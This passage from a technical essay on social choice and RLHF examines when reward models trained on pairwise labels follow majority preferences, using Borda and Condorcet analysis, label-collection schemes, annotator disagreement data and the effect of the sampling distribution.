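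Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss needs many more labellers, and that it is identical to ordinary RLHF when each pair has only one labeller. They describe the consistency of current practice as "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets. If they are right, a developer who bought more labels for each pair and trained with ordinary RLHF would get a model that went against the majority more often.

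### How developers collect labels

InstructGPT fits the assumption closely, since one labeller's ranking supplied a label for every pair of responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rarely paid a second contractor to judge the same comparison. Having one person rank all the responses to a prompt is a stronger condition than the theorem requires. A single person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a reward model that can give each response any score reproduces that ranking. In this case, the theorem amounts to the observation that a voting rule with one voter should agree with that voter.

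Many other datasets contain only two responses per prompt. The theorem also applies to them, but it guarantees only that the response the labeller chose gets the higher score.

Between these extremes, a dataset may contain several responses to a prompt and labels for only some of the pairs. The theorem doesn't apply here because the responses are not all compared with the same alternatives. Pásztor and colleagues point out that, when preferences form a cycle, which pair is left unlabelled can determine which response the reward model ranks first. Suppose the labels rank red over blue, blue over green and green over red. With all three labels, the colours tie. Red comes first if the label for green and red is missing, and blue comes first if the label for red and blue is missing. Labelling every pair soon becomes expensive, since 10 responses form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

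Some public datasets do collect several opinions and merge them before training. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations with an AI assistant. Several volunteers ranked the replies to each message, and the project merged their rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, also known as *ranked pairs*. The standard form of this voting rule sorts the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle. For the colours, it first accepts red over green, by 5 to 0, and then both of blue's 3-to-2 victories, so the merged ranking is blue, red, green.

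Ranked pairs is Condorcet-consistent, so a reward model trained on the merged rankings gets its agreement with majorities from a deliberate vote, however many labels remain in the final dataset. Those majorities are still only of the volunteers who happened to rank those replies. Kilcher and colleagues warn that a small number of very active users contributed much of the data, and most of the contributors who answered their survey were men.

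Halpern and colleagues think it is common to take a majority vote before training the reward model. According to their survey, many prominent deployments deliberately reduce people's judgements to a majority label and treat disagreement as noise. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which one paid contractor labels each comparison, and practice probably varies. In both cases, the reward model receives all-or-nothing labels, so the Copeland argument applies to each prompt. Whether those labels represent the majority of the population depends on how many people voted.

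### A majority of one

The theorem makes the reward model respect the majority of people only if the recorded labels usually match what most people would choose.

The colour example shows how often they fail to. Suppose a large population is divided like the five people, and for each pair of colours we draw one person at random to label it. Blue beats red and green with probability 0.6 each, so it wins both comparisons in 36% of datasets. Red always beats green, so it comes first whenever it beats blue, which happens in 40% of datasets. In the remaining 24%, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so the three colours tie. The theorem holds in all these datasets, but red comes first more often than blue.

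The next table extends the calculation to other ways of collecting labels. These figures are illustrations, not published results.

| How the labels are collected | Blue first | Red first | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, from different people | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Three labels per pair, from different people, ordinary loss | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Three labels per pair, from different people, majority vote first | 42% | 35% | 23% |
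| One person ranks all three colours | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The same three people rank all three colours, majority vote first | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Xiao and colleagues are right that extra labels hurt under the ordinary loss and help somewhat under theirs, but the improvement is slow. When different people judge each pair, it takes seven labels per pair for blue to come first in even half of the datasets, and about 65 for it to do so in 90%. Having the same person judge all the pairs helps much more than tripling the number of labels, because a single person's preferences are consistent with one another.

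When a randomly chosen person compares blue with red, the probability that they favour blue equals the share of people who prefer it. So across many datasets with one label per pair, each colour's average number of wins equals its summed Borda score. Red does so well with single labels because it has the highest score. Collecting one label per pair still applies the Borda rule, but with much more noise.

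The noise sometimes helps the majority by giving its favourite a chance to win when it would otherwise be certain to lose. Suppose a share $q$ of people rank blue first and the rest rank it last, with everyone preferring red to green. With plenty of labels, the ordinary fit puts red first whenever $q$ is below two-thirds, even if a majority ranks blue first. If each comparison instead gets one label from a different person, blue comes first with probability $q^2$, which is at most 44% in this range. If one person labels every comparison, the probability is $q$. Above two-thirds, the ordinary fit already puts blue first, so the noise hurts the majority. At $q = 80\%$, single labels from different people put blue first in only 64% of datasets.

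If different people label different pairs, a response that a majority prefers to every rival is less likely to win all its comparisons in a longer list. For example, if 60% of people prefer it to each of eight rivals, it wins all eight labels less than 2% of the time. It may still collect the most wins, but the theorem no longer guarantees it first place.

Data on harmful content suggest that small panels are unreliable in practice too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated small annotation budgets by repeatedly drawing pools of annotators, and found that the majority's classification often depended on which annotators were drawn. Less consistent annotators also tended to judge content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and the average harm rating. A single label may therefore come from someone who is both inconsistent and systematically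 more permissive. Unreliable panels also affect other repairs that start from the majority's choice on each pair, such as the linear program of Nasipuri and colleagues. These repairs can satisfy every axiom with respect to the recorded majorities and still disagree with the majorities in the population.

When one person ranks all the responses, the result is a *random dictatorship*, a rule that picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. It respects unanimous preferences, and nobody can gain by misreporting their own, whereas blue's supporters could under the Borda rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove versions of both properties for AI systems that make many decisions. But a random dictatorship follows each group in proportion to its size instead of following the majority,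 so red's supporters still get their way 40% of the time.

Later papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, cite the theorem without disputing it, and no published reply seems to raise the objection that its majority may be one person. The objection matters less where people largely agree, because one person's label then usually matches the majority view. But in those cases the ordinary Borda ranking is usually right too, which leaves little for the theorem to explain.

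### When similar prompts share a reward model

The analysis so far assumes that the scores for each prompt can be set independently. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so labels on one prompt also affect its scores on similar prompts. Different labellers may disagree across these similar prompts, so the model can still be trained on split opinions even if every pair has only one label.

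Suppose a dataset contains many prompts that ask for the best colour in slightly different words, and a different person ranks the three colours for each prompt. The theorem's assumption then holds exactly within each prompt. But if the network's score for each colour doesn't depend on the wording, it has only three scores to fit to all the rankings. Blue will win about 60% of its comparisons with red and about 60% of its comparisons with green, while red will win all of its comparisons with green. These are the original vote shares, and the best fit to them puts red first.

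If $k$ of $N$ people rank blue first, blue gets $2k$ wins and red gets $2N - k$, so blue leads only if more than two-thirds of them rank it first. Under the ordinary loss, the majority's favourite therefore leads less often as the dataset grows: 60% of the time with one prompt, 18% with 30 prompts, and less than 1% with 300.

Taking a majority vote on each prompt may not be enough to prevent this. If three people vote on every prompt, blue wins 64.8% of the majority votes on each of its pairs. That is below two-thirds, so with many prompts the pooled fit puts red first. With five voters, blue wins 68.3% and comes first. The modified loss guarantees the majority axioms for each prompt separately, but this guarantee extends to the pooled fit only if the vote on each prompt is reliable enough.

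*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) provides the closest published support for this objection. A typical reward model computes the reward from a list of features of the prompt and response, called an *embedding*. Two responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that training then fits the reward, in effect, to the average vote share over all the responses that share an embedding. In the cycle formed by Ana, Bob and Carla, for instance, red beats blue with two-thirds of the votes and green gets only one-third against blue. If red and green have the same embedding, the two shares average to one half, which hides the disagreement.

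Their analysis averages over different responses to the same prompt, whereas the colour illustration averages over different prompts. The mechanism is the same, but nobody seems to have published the objection for averaging over prompts. Dong and colleagues mention the one-label theorem without criticising it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features, that labellers always choose the option they prefer, and that who labels a query doesn't depend on what the query is. They show that a single model trained on everyone's anonymous comparisons then has the same average effect on each person's welfare as letting a randomly chosen labeller decide every query. This is because fitting the Bradley-Terry model makes the feature-weighted average of its predicted choices equal to that of the labellers' choices. If each colour has its own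 feature, this is the Borda equation, so red keeps its small lead over blue.

The equivalence holds for a model that chooses between two options with the fitted probabilities. RLHF usually then optimises the reward, and under strong optimisation the model chooses red nearly every time, even though red's lead is small. The red minority then gets far more than the 40% that a random dictatorship would give it.

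How far real reward models pool their labels is an empirical question. Few prompts are paraphrases of each other, and a large enough network could learn separate scores for each. If it memorised every label, it would satisfy the theorem on its training data. OpenAI tried to avoid such memorisation with InstructGPT. An early reward model overfitted after one pass through the shuffled comparisons, and OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

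Memorised labels would also have been of little use, because the last stage of training uses new responses that nobody has labelled. The theorem doesn't cover these responses. Their scores can come only from patterns that the network learned from many people's judgements of other responses. InstructGPT's reward models learned such patterns. They predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had never seen almost as well as those of the labellers who trained them. A model that had only memorised one person's ranking for each prompt could not have done that.

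## Do people disagree in the ways that make the axioms matter?

RLHF can overrule a majority only when people disagree in a particular pattern. In the colour example, a modest majority prefers blue to each of its rivals, while everyone prefers red to green. If people rarely disagree about real responses in this way, RLHF could violate the majority axioms in theory and still follow the majority in almost every real case. This explanation would hold however many people labelled each comparison, unlike the explanation from single labels.

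### When the Borda order and the majority order coincide

The Borda ranking cannot contradict a majority when preferences satisfy *strong transitivity*. This condition requires that if a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, then the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as the larger of those two. For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, at least 75% must prefer A to C.

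To see why this is enough, take two responses A and B, with a majority preferring A. We need to show that A does at least as well as B against every third response $z$:

$$P(A \succ z) \;\geq\; P(B \succ z)$$

If $z$ is below both A and B in the majority's order, then A beats B and B beats $z$, so by strong transitivity A beats $z$ by at least as much as B does. If $z$ is above both, then $z$ beats A and A beats B, so $z$ beats B by at least as much as it beats A. If $z$ is between them, A gets at least half the votes against $z$ and B gets at most half. A also beats B directly, so its average win rate is higher than B's. The Borda order is therefore the same as the majority order.

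Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove this for identity preference optimisation, a related training method that also favours responses in the order of their Borda scores. By the Borda theorem, the result carries over to the reward in RLHF. The inequality holds for each rival separately, so making some responses more common in the data can't reverse the order. (If labellers compare particular *pairs* far more often than others, the order can still go wrong with four or more responses.)

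Strong transitivity holds whenever people are noisy judges of a shared standard. Suppose each response has a quality $q$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another increases with the difference in quality. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the quality difference is largest between A and C, so people choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B or B over C. The function relating quality to choice doesn't have to be logistic, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If it has another shape, a developer who uses Bradley-Terry will get the sizes of the reward gaps wrong but still rank the responses correctly.

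The colour example violates strong transitivity. The majority's order is blue, red, green, and all five people prefer red to green, so it would require all five to prefer blue to green, but only three do. Yet the example contains no cycle, so showing that cycles are rare isn't enough to show that RLHF follows majorities.

However, a violation of strong transitivity doesn't always cause a wrong ranking. In the exercise by Noothigattu and colleagues with uniformly drawn vote shares, two-thirds of the cases violate strong transitivity, but the Bradley-Terry fit departs from the majority's ranking in only a sixth of all cases. The fit therefore still matches the majority's ranking in three-quarters of the violations.

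Real responses probably violate the condition most often when some pairs are much easier to compare than others. For example, people might compare a short answer, a long answer, and a copy of the long answer with a small mistake. Nearly everyone prefers the correct long answer to the flawed one, but the choice between short and long is a matter of taste. If 60% of people prefer the short answer to either long one, the Borda winner depends on the other 40%. If more than half of this group would still choose the flawed long answer over the short one, the correct long answer comes first. If less than half would, the short answer comes first, as the majority prefers.

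Chen and colleagues give a rough indication of how often strong transitivity might hold. They took 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, where annotators scored responses on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer2, including complexity and verbosity, and selected four responses to each prompt. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. The resulting preferences were strongly transitive for 4,924 prompts (66%) and cyclic for 118 (under 2%). The researchers excluded the remaining third because their experiments concerned the other two groups. That third is where RLHF might overrule a Condorcet winner, because its preferences have no cycles but are not strongly transitive, as in the colour example. However, the conflicts came from the random choice of quality rather than from people's votes, and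 the method assumes that a more verbose or complex answer is better.

### Do more responses make cycles inevitable?

Some theoretical work suggests that majority preferences over language-model responses will almost always contain cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) first shows that, when there are no ties, a reward model's scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Training may not find such scores even when they exist. In the colour example, scores of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green match every majority preference, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't produce them.

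They then prove that with $n$ responses and at least three labellers,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one cycle}) \;\geq\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding every cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the list of responses grows.

The theorem assumes that each labeller independently draws a complete ranking from the *Luce model*. In this model every response has a positive weight, and a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are, and the theorem's constants depend on these limits and on the number of labellers.

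Because the limits are fixed, a longer list packs more responses into the same range of quality. If the weights lie between 1 and 3, for instance, no response beats any other with a probability above 75%, even in a list of a million. This may reasonably describe a strong model's many acceptable answers to one prompt, but it rules out lists that include hopeless answers.

A more important limitation is that the cycles come from the small number of labellers, not from the preferences of the wider population. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks response $i$ above response $j$ is

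$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are their weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. If the weights differ, a large enough population has no cycles at all and satisfies strong transitivity. A panel of three produces cycles because chance plays a large part in three people's rankings, and a longer list offers more opportunities for three responses to end up in a circle. The theorem therefore shows that the *recorded* majorities of a fixed panel will conflict, which strengthens the case against treating a few labels as the voice of the majority.

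Frequent cycles don't necessarily mean that RLHF violates an axiom. One cycle among three poor answers satisfies the theorem but has no bearing on which answer should come first. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the list of $n$ responses grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers, and the rate approaches $1/n$ for larger panels. Condorcet consistency applies only when there is a Condorcet winner. Frequent cycles would therefore support the complaint that a single score can't represent majority preferences, but they would also reduce the number of cases in which RLHF fails to rank first a response that beats all others.

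For short lists of responses, neither cycles nor cases where the Borda rule overrules a Condorcet winner are very common. Three responses allow six possible rankings, and Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six produce a cycle. Across these divisions, the Borda rule picks the Condorcet winner about 91% of the time when there is one, so it overrules a Condorcet winner in roughly 8% of all cases.

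### Condorcet winners in elections

Real votes produce fewer cycles than random votes. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Number of votes held | Average number of options | Average number of voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
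| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |

The averages for the online polls include only polls that have a Condorcet winner. Of the four, the online polls are the closest to preference data for language models, since they have more options and far fewer voters. With about 33 voters, chance can easily reverse a narrow majority or produce a tie, and a tie can also leave a poll without a strict Condorcet winner. So the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people have stranger preferences online.

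Cycles also appear to be rare in national elections, as in the official elections in the table. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. A cycle left no winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Weighting respondents to correct for under-represented groups removed the cycle in Peru. Cycles remained very rare across 10,000 new samples drawn from each election's respondents to allow for chance.

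Their explanation is that political preferences are structured. If voters judge parties mainly by their position on one left-right scale, and each voter likes a party less the further it is from their own position, preferences are *single-peaked*. Single-peaked preferences can't produce a majority cycle. Preferences about responses may often have this structure too. Someone who wants a one-line answer probably prefers a paragraph to a page, and opinions about formality or caution could work similarly.

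Single-peaked preferences don't prevent the failure in the colour example, which weakens this explanation of RLHF's success. Suppose blue is a short answer, red a medium one and green a long one. Three people like the short answer best and the long one least. The other two like the medium answer best and prefer the long one to the short one. Everyone's preferences are single-peaked, but the Borda rule still picks the medium answer over the majority's favourite.

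With three responses on such a scale and equally frequent comparisons, we can say exactly when this happens. Let $t$ be the share of people whose favourite is at one end, $b$ the share whose favourite is in the middle, and $a$ the fraction of that middle group who prefer this end to the opposite one. The end response gets $2t + ab$ Borda points per person, and the middle response gets $1 + b$. The end response is a majority winner that loses first place if

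$$\tfrac{1}{2} \;<\; t \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b(1-a)}{2}$$

If fewer than half the people favour each extreme, the middle response is the Condorcet winner and the Borda rule always picks it. So the Borda rule can miss the Condorcet winner only when a majority of no more than two-thirds favours one extreme. Suppose 55% want a short answer, 25% a medium one and 20% a long one, and the middle group has no overall lean. The Borda rule then picks the medium answer, but it would pick the short one if 57% wanted it and 23% wanted the medium one.

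The frequency of cycles is less relevant than how often the Borda rule picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, measured this on rankings from sports, music charts and statistical indicators. They drew many elections from these data, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of the elections, and the Borda rule picked it in 88% of those. So in about 10% of all the elections, there was a Condorcet winner but the Borda rule picked another candidate, close to the 8% from the artificial three-response exercise.

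Results varied widely around the average. When the votes were nearly identical, such as weekly rankings of the same tennis players, the Borda rule picked the Condorcet winner at least 95% of the time. On data from Formula 1 motor races, it did so only 77% of the time. In an election where each vote ranked cities by one of 12 quality-of-life indicators, only 37% of the samples had a Condorcet winner. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, also averaged 88%. This is a little surprising, because *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) cites earlier work in which the Borda rule found the Condorcet winner more often than plurality on random rankings.

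Hardly any of these votes are people's opinions about alternatives, and none concern text. Votes based on lap times or crime rates can't substitute for labellers' judgments. But the Borda rule's record in these data depends heavily on how much the voters agree, so we need to know how much people agree about responses.

### How much labellers disagree

The most commonly reported figure is the rate at which two labellers agree, but very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same rate. OpenAI's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time when they compared responses for InstructGPT. We would expect this rate if every pair of responses split people about 84% to 16%, or if 45% of pairs were unanimous and the rest split people evenly. In the first case, strong transitivity holds as long as there are no cycles, because all the margins are equal. The second case resembles the colour example,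 with near-unanimity on some pairs and close contests on others, so the Borda rule could easily overrule majorities.

Some disagreement is not a conflict of preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to compare 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with two students for each pair. The two made the same choice 59% of the time. In another 22% of cases only one had a preference, and in the remaining 19% they chose opposite responses. The students also rated each response separately, and these ratings contradicted their own comparisons in 12% of cases, so a good part of the conflict between people could be inconsistency within each person. The pairs that divided students most sharply in comparisons were mostly not the ones that divided them in separate ratings.

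Purely random answers neither cause nor cure a violation of the majority axioms. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all answers are coin flips, the observed share who prefer A to B becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P(A \succ B) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If careless labelling affects all pairs equally, it shrinks every margin by the same factor. In a large population, this lowers the agreement rate but doesn't change the majority order or the Borda order, so it doesn't make a reversal more likely.

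On questions about values, people may not have stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions without having a settled opinion, or form one on the spot that depends on the wording. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority's classification changed on 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. For these prompts, it isn't clear which majority an aggregation rule should respect. The researchers think people's preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better than the other.

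*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence about the causes of disagreement. It uses the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side considered their choice significantly better.

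The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements by hand. The table shows the most common causes. A single disagreement can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |
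| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |

Most of these are real differences in what people want, most commonly about length. Length preferences could well be single-peaked, so cycles may be uncommon, but a bare majority for short answers could still lose to a medium-length compromise. Annotators also sometimes miss errors or weigh them differently, but when two responses are similar and only one contains an obvious error, they could agree almost unanimously, as the failure requires.

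Disagreement is necessary for RLHF to overrule a majority, but it isn't sufficient, so we can't infer how often that happens from the 39% and 24% disagreement rates. Each comparison involves only two responses, and the Borda rule and majority voting can't conflict when there are only two options.

Standard reward models also capture disagreement poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the models predicted about as strong a preference on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's label, rather than just the majority label, didn't fix this. On pairs in MultiPref that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels still predicted an average share of 66% for the response it scored higher, compared with 58% for one trained on all the labels. The Borda theorem assumes that the reward reflects how many people prefer each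 response. If a real reward model predicts similar preferences for divisive and near-unanimous pairs, its rankings may follow the Borda order less closely than theory predicts, and some of its errors will be unrelated to voting.

### Cycles in an AI judge's choices

AI judges often replace human labellers, and even a single judge can have cyclic preferences. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had various language models judge every pair among four responses to the same prompt. Each judge's choices contained a cycle on 5% to 9% of prompts, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin tosses would produce a cycle on about 62% of prompts, so these judges were fairly consistent.

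The researchers attribute the cycles mainly to random error. They built a training reward that leaves out comparisons likely to have caused a cycle, and it outperformed several simpler ways of combining the judge's choices on most of their benchmarks. This suggests that resolving a judge's contradictions can improve training. It isn't evidence for the majority axioms, because the cycles came from one judge contradicting itself rather than from disagreement among consistent people.

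### The missing measurement

To measure how often RLHF overrules a majority, researchers would need several people to fully rank at least three responses to the same prompt, or to compare every pair of them. They could then check whether the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner. No published study seems to have done this for language-model responses.

The closest recent resource is Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains more than 233,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people judged the same set of responses. The team also separately surveyed 15,000 people in these countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four responses to each, so about 5,000 people chose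 for each prompt.

Each person's choice of a favourite shows that they prefer it to each of the other three responses, but not how they rank those three. The survey can therefore show whether a response is a majority winner. When none is, it generally can't identify the Condorcet winner, and it can't provide the Borda scores. A researcher could still run a partial test by checking how often a reward model fails to rank a majority winner first.

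OpenAssistant comes closer to the data needed in one respect, because its volunteers ranked responses separately. Comparing the Borda and majority orders from these rankings would be a direct test, although the number of volunteers per message was small. Small panels are a problem even with complete rankings, because an apparent reversal could easily be due to who happened to take part. If 60% of the population prefers one response to another, a random panel of 10 favours it only 63% of the time, with a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance of favouring the other response.

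### Where people agree, and where they don't

Halpern and colleagues suggested that reward-based methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and the available data make this plausible. Annotators did not substantially disagree on 61% of the pairs in MultiPref and 76% of those in HelpSteer2. Much of InstructGPT's improvement was also by standards that nearly everyone shares.

But nobody seems to have tested the claim by measuring RLHF's improvement separately on prompts where people agree and prompts where they don't. High agreement may also partly reflect which responses labellers see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues wrote responses to everyday prompts that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who has suffered a loss. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English,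 though, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. On average, a model's set of four responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Labellers can't disagree about religious comfort if no response offers it, so a dataset can record broad agreement among people who would want different answers.

The survey also gives some reason to expect that the Borda rule and majority rule often agree even on these prompts. In all five countries, most people's average choices were near the balanced position between the two sets of values. Both rules choose a balanced response if one is available, preferences are single-peaked, and neither side has a majority. The rules are more likely to disagree where a small majority firmly wants one side.

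Known disagreements occur on a few types of prompt. People differ about how long an explanation should be, how technical to make it for an unknown reader, and which of two poems or stories is better. They also interpret vague requests differently, as when a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server and doesn't say whether it should describe itself or act like one. Overruling a majority on such prompts would usually do little harm, since many of the people overruled would find the other answer acceptable. The harm could be much greater where people disagree about whether to refuse a borderline request, whether to treat a political question neutrally, or how to respond to someone's faith. People's answers are also least stable on these prompts, so it is hardest to establish what the majority wants there.

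## Do response sampling, regularisation and the reward model's features limit the damage?

Whether RLHF overrules a majority on a contested prompt depends partly on how developers train the model. They decide which responses labellers compare, how strongly a penalty holds the model to its reference policy, and which features of a response the reward model uses. The simplest voting analysis gives every response an equal share of the comparisons and leaves out the penalty and the features.

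### How the mix of responses changes the winner

A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses that labellers saw it with, so a different mix can produce a different winner. In the colour example, let $b$, $r$ and $g$ be the shares of blue, red and green among the sampled responses, and suppose each comparison draws two responses independently. A response sometimes meets a copy of itself, which counts as half a win. (Such comparisons add only a constant to the Bradley-Terry loss, so leaving them out doesn't change the reward.) The scores of blue and red are

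$$B(\text{blue}) = 0.5b + 0.6r + 0.6g, \qquad B(\text{red}) = 0.4b + 0.5r + g$$

The three shares add up to 1, so blue's lead over red is

$$0.1(b + r) - 0.4g = 0.1 - 0.5g$$

Blue therefore overtakes red once green makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, regardless of how the rest are split between blue and red. When all three are sampled equally, green makes up a third of the responses and red wins.

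Real datasets may often fall on the favourable side of this threshold. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which presumably gave few answers that nobody would choose. But the threshold depends on people's preferences. If only 51% of people preferred blue to each rival, and everyone still preferred red to green, green would have to make up less than 2% of the samples.

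Chen and colleagues proved general versions of both points for identity preference optimisation (IPO). This method comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to avoid the assumption that a reward for each response can stand in for preferences between pairs. IPO maximises the chance that people prefer the model's answer to a sampled response, minus the usual KL penalty. Its solution is

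$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,B_\mu(y)/\lambda}$$

where $B_\mu(y)$ is the Borda score when the alternatives come from the sampling distribution $\mu$. The Borda score takes the place that the reward has in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for any sampling distribution, so results about the *order* of responses under IPO also hold for an idealised RLHF reward model.

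For any sampling distribution the developer picks, there is a profile on which the Condorcet winner does not come first. Suppose the worst of three responses makes up a share $g$ of the samples, the best beats each of the others in a share $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{g}{4}$ of comparisons, and the second beats the worst in a share $1 - \tfrac{g}{4}$. When $g$ is 10%, these shares are 52.5% and 97.5%, and the second response has a higher Borda score than the best. Showing labellers fewer weak responses prevents some reversals, but a response preferred by a narrow enough majority can still lose.

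The second, more encouraging result is that for every profile with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution puts it first. If nearly all the samples are copies of the Condorcet winner, it scores about one half and every other response scores less. This proof seems circular, because the developer would have to know the winner in advance, but Chen and colleagues reply that the distribution only has to favour better responses, as the output of a well-trained model probably does. They suggest estimating people's preferences from early comparisons and adjusting the samples accordingly, but leave the method to future work.

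Getting the whole ranking right is harder. With three responses and no cycle, sampling mostly the middle one always gives the majority's order, since the best response beats it and the worst loses to it. With four, it may be that no distribution works, because the top two and the bottom two may each be ranked correctly only when that pair makes up most of the samples, which can't be true of both pairs at once. Under strong transitivity, every distribution gives the majority's order.

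### When the model supplies its own comparisons

The easiest way to get better samples is to generate them with the latest version of the model. This quickly fixes the colour example. After one round of RLHF with equal sampling and $\lambda = 1$, the model answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. If labellers then compare answers sampled from this model, green makes up less than 20% of them, and the next reward model ranks blue first.

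One drawback of sampling better responses is that the model's answers become less varied. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and both beat each of 98 poor responses 99% of the time. If all 100 responses are equally common in the samples, A and B are almost always compared with the same poor responses, and their Borda scores differ by only 0.002. If the samples contain only A and B, the difference is 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, IPO splits its probability between them about 51 to 49 in the first case and 88 to 12 in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that better samples widen gaps in this way when preferences are strongly transitive and meet a further condition, which holds when a few good responses are much better than a long tail of poor ones.

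A single round of RLHF is less exposed to this effect, because the fitted reward gap is the same for every sampling distribution if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The effect returns when their choices don't follow the model. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for direct preference optimisation.

Repeated rounds add a second source of concentration, because developers sometimes also update the reference policy. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the reference follows the latest model, from 0 for the original reference to 1 for the latest model itself. If training settles, the formula for IPO gives

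$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,B_\mu(y)/(\lambda(1-\alpha))}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore has the same effect as making the KL coefficient ten times smaller. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing holds the model back, and Chen and colleagues prove that under strongly transitive preferences it ends up giving a single response.

That response is the Condorcet winner, so the collapse does not violate any majority axiom. People who prefer a different response lose out, as they do when ordinary RLHF causes preference collapse.

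When majorities form a cycle, a model that trains on its own answers may never settle, as with self-play. For a symmetrical cycle like that of Ana, Bob and Carla, and an even-handed reference, Chen and colleagues show that the model oscillates if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 s^2}{3\lambda^2} > 1$$

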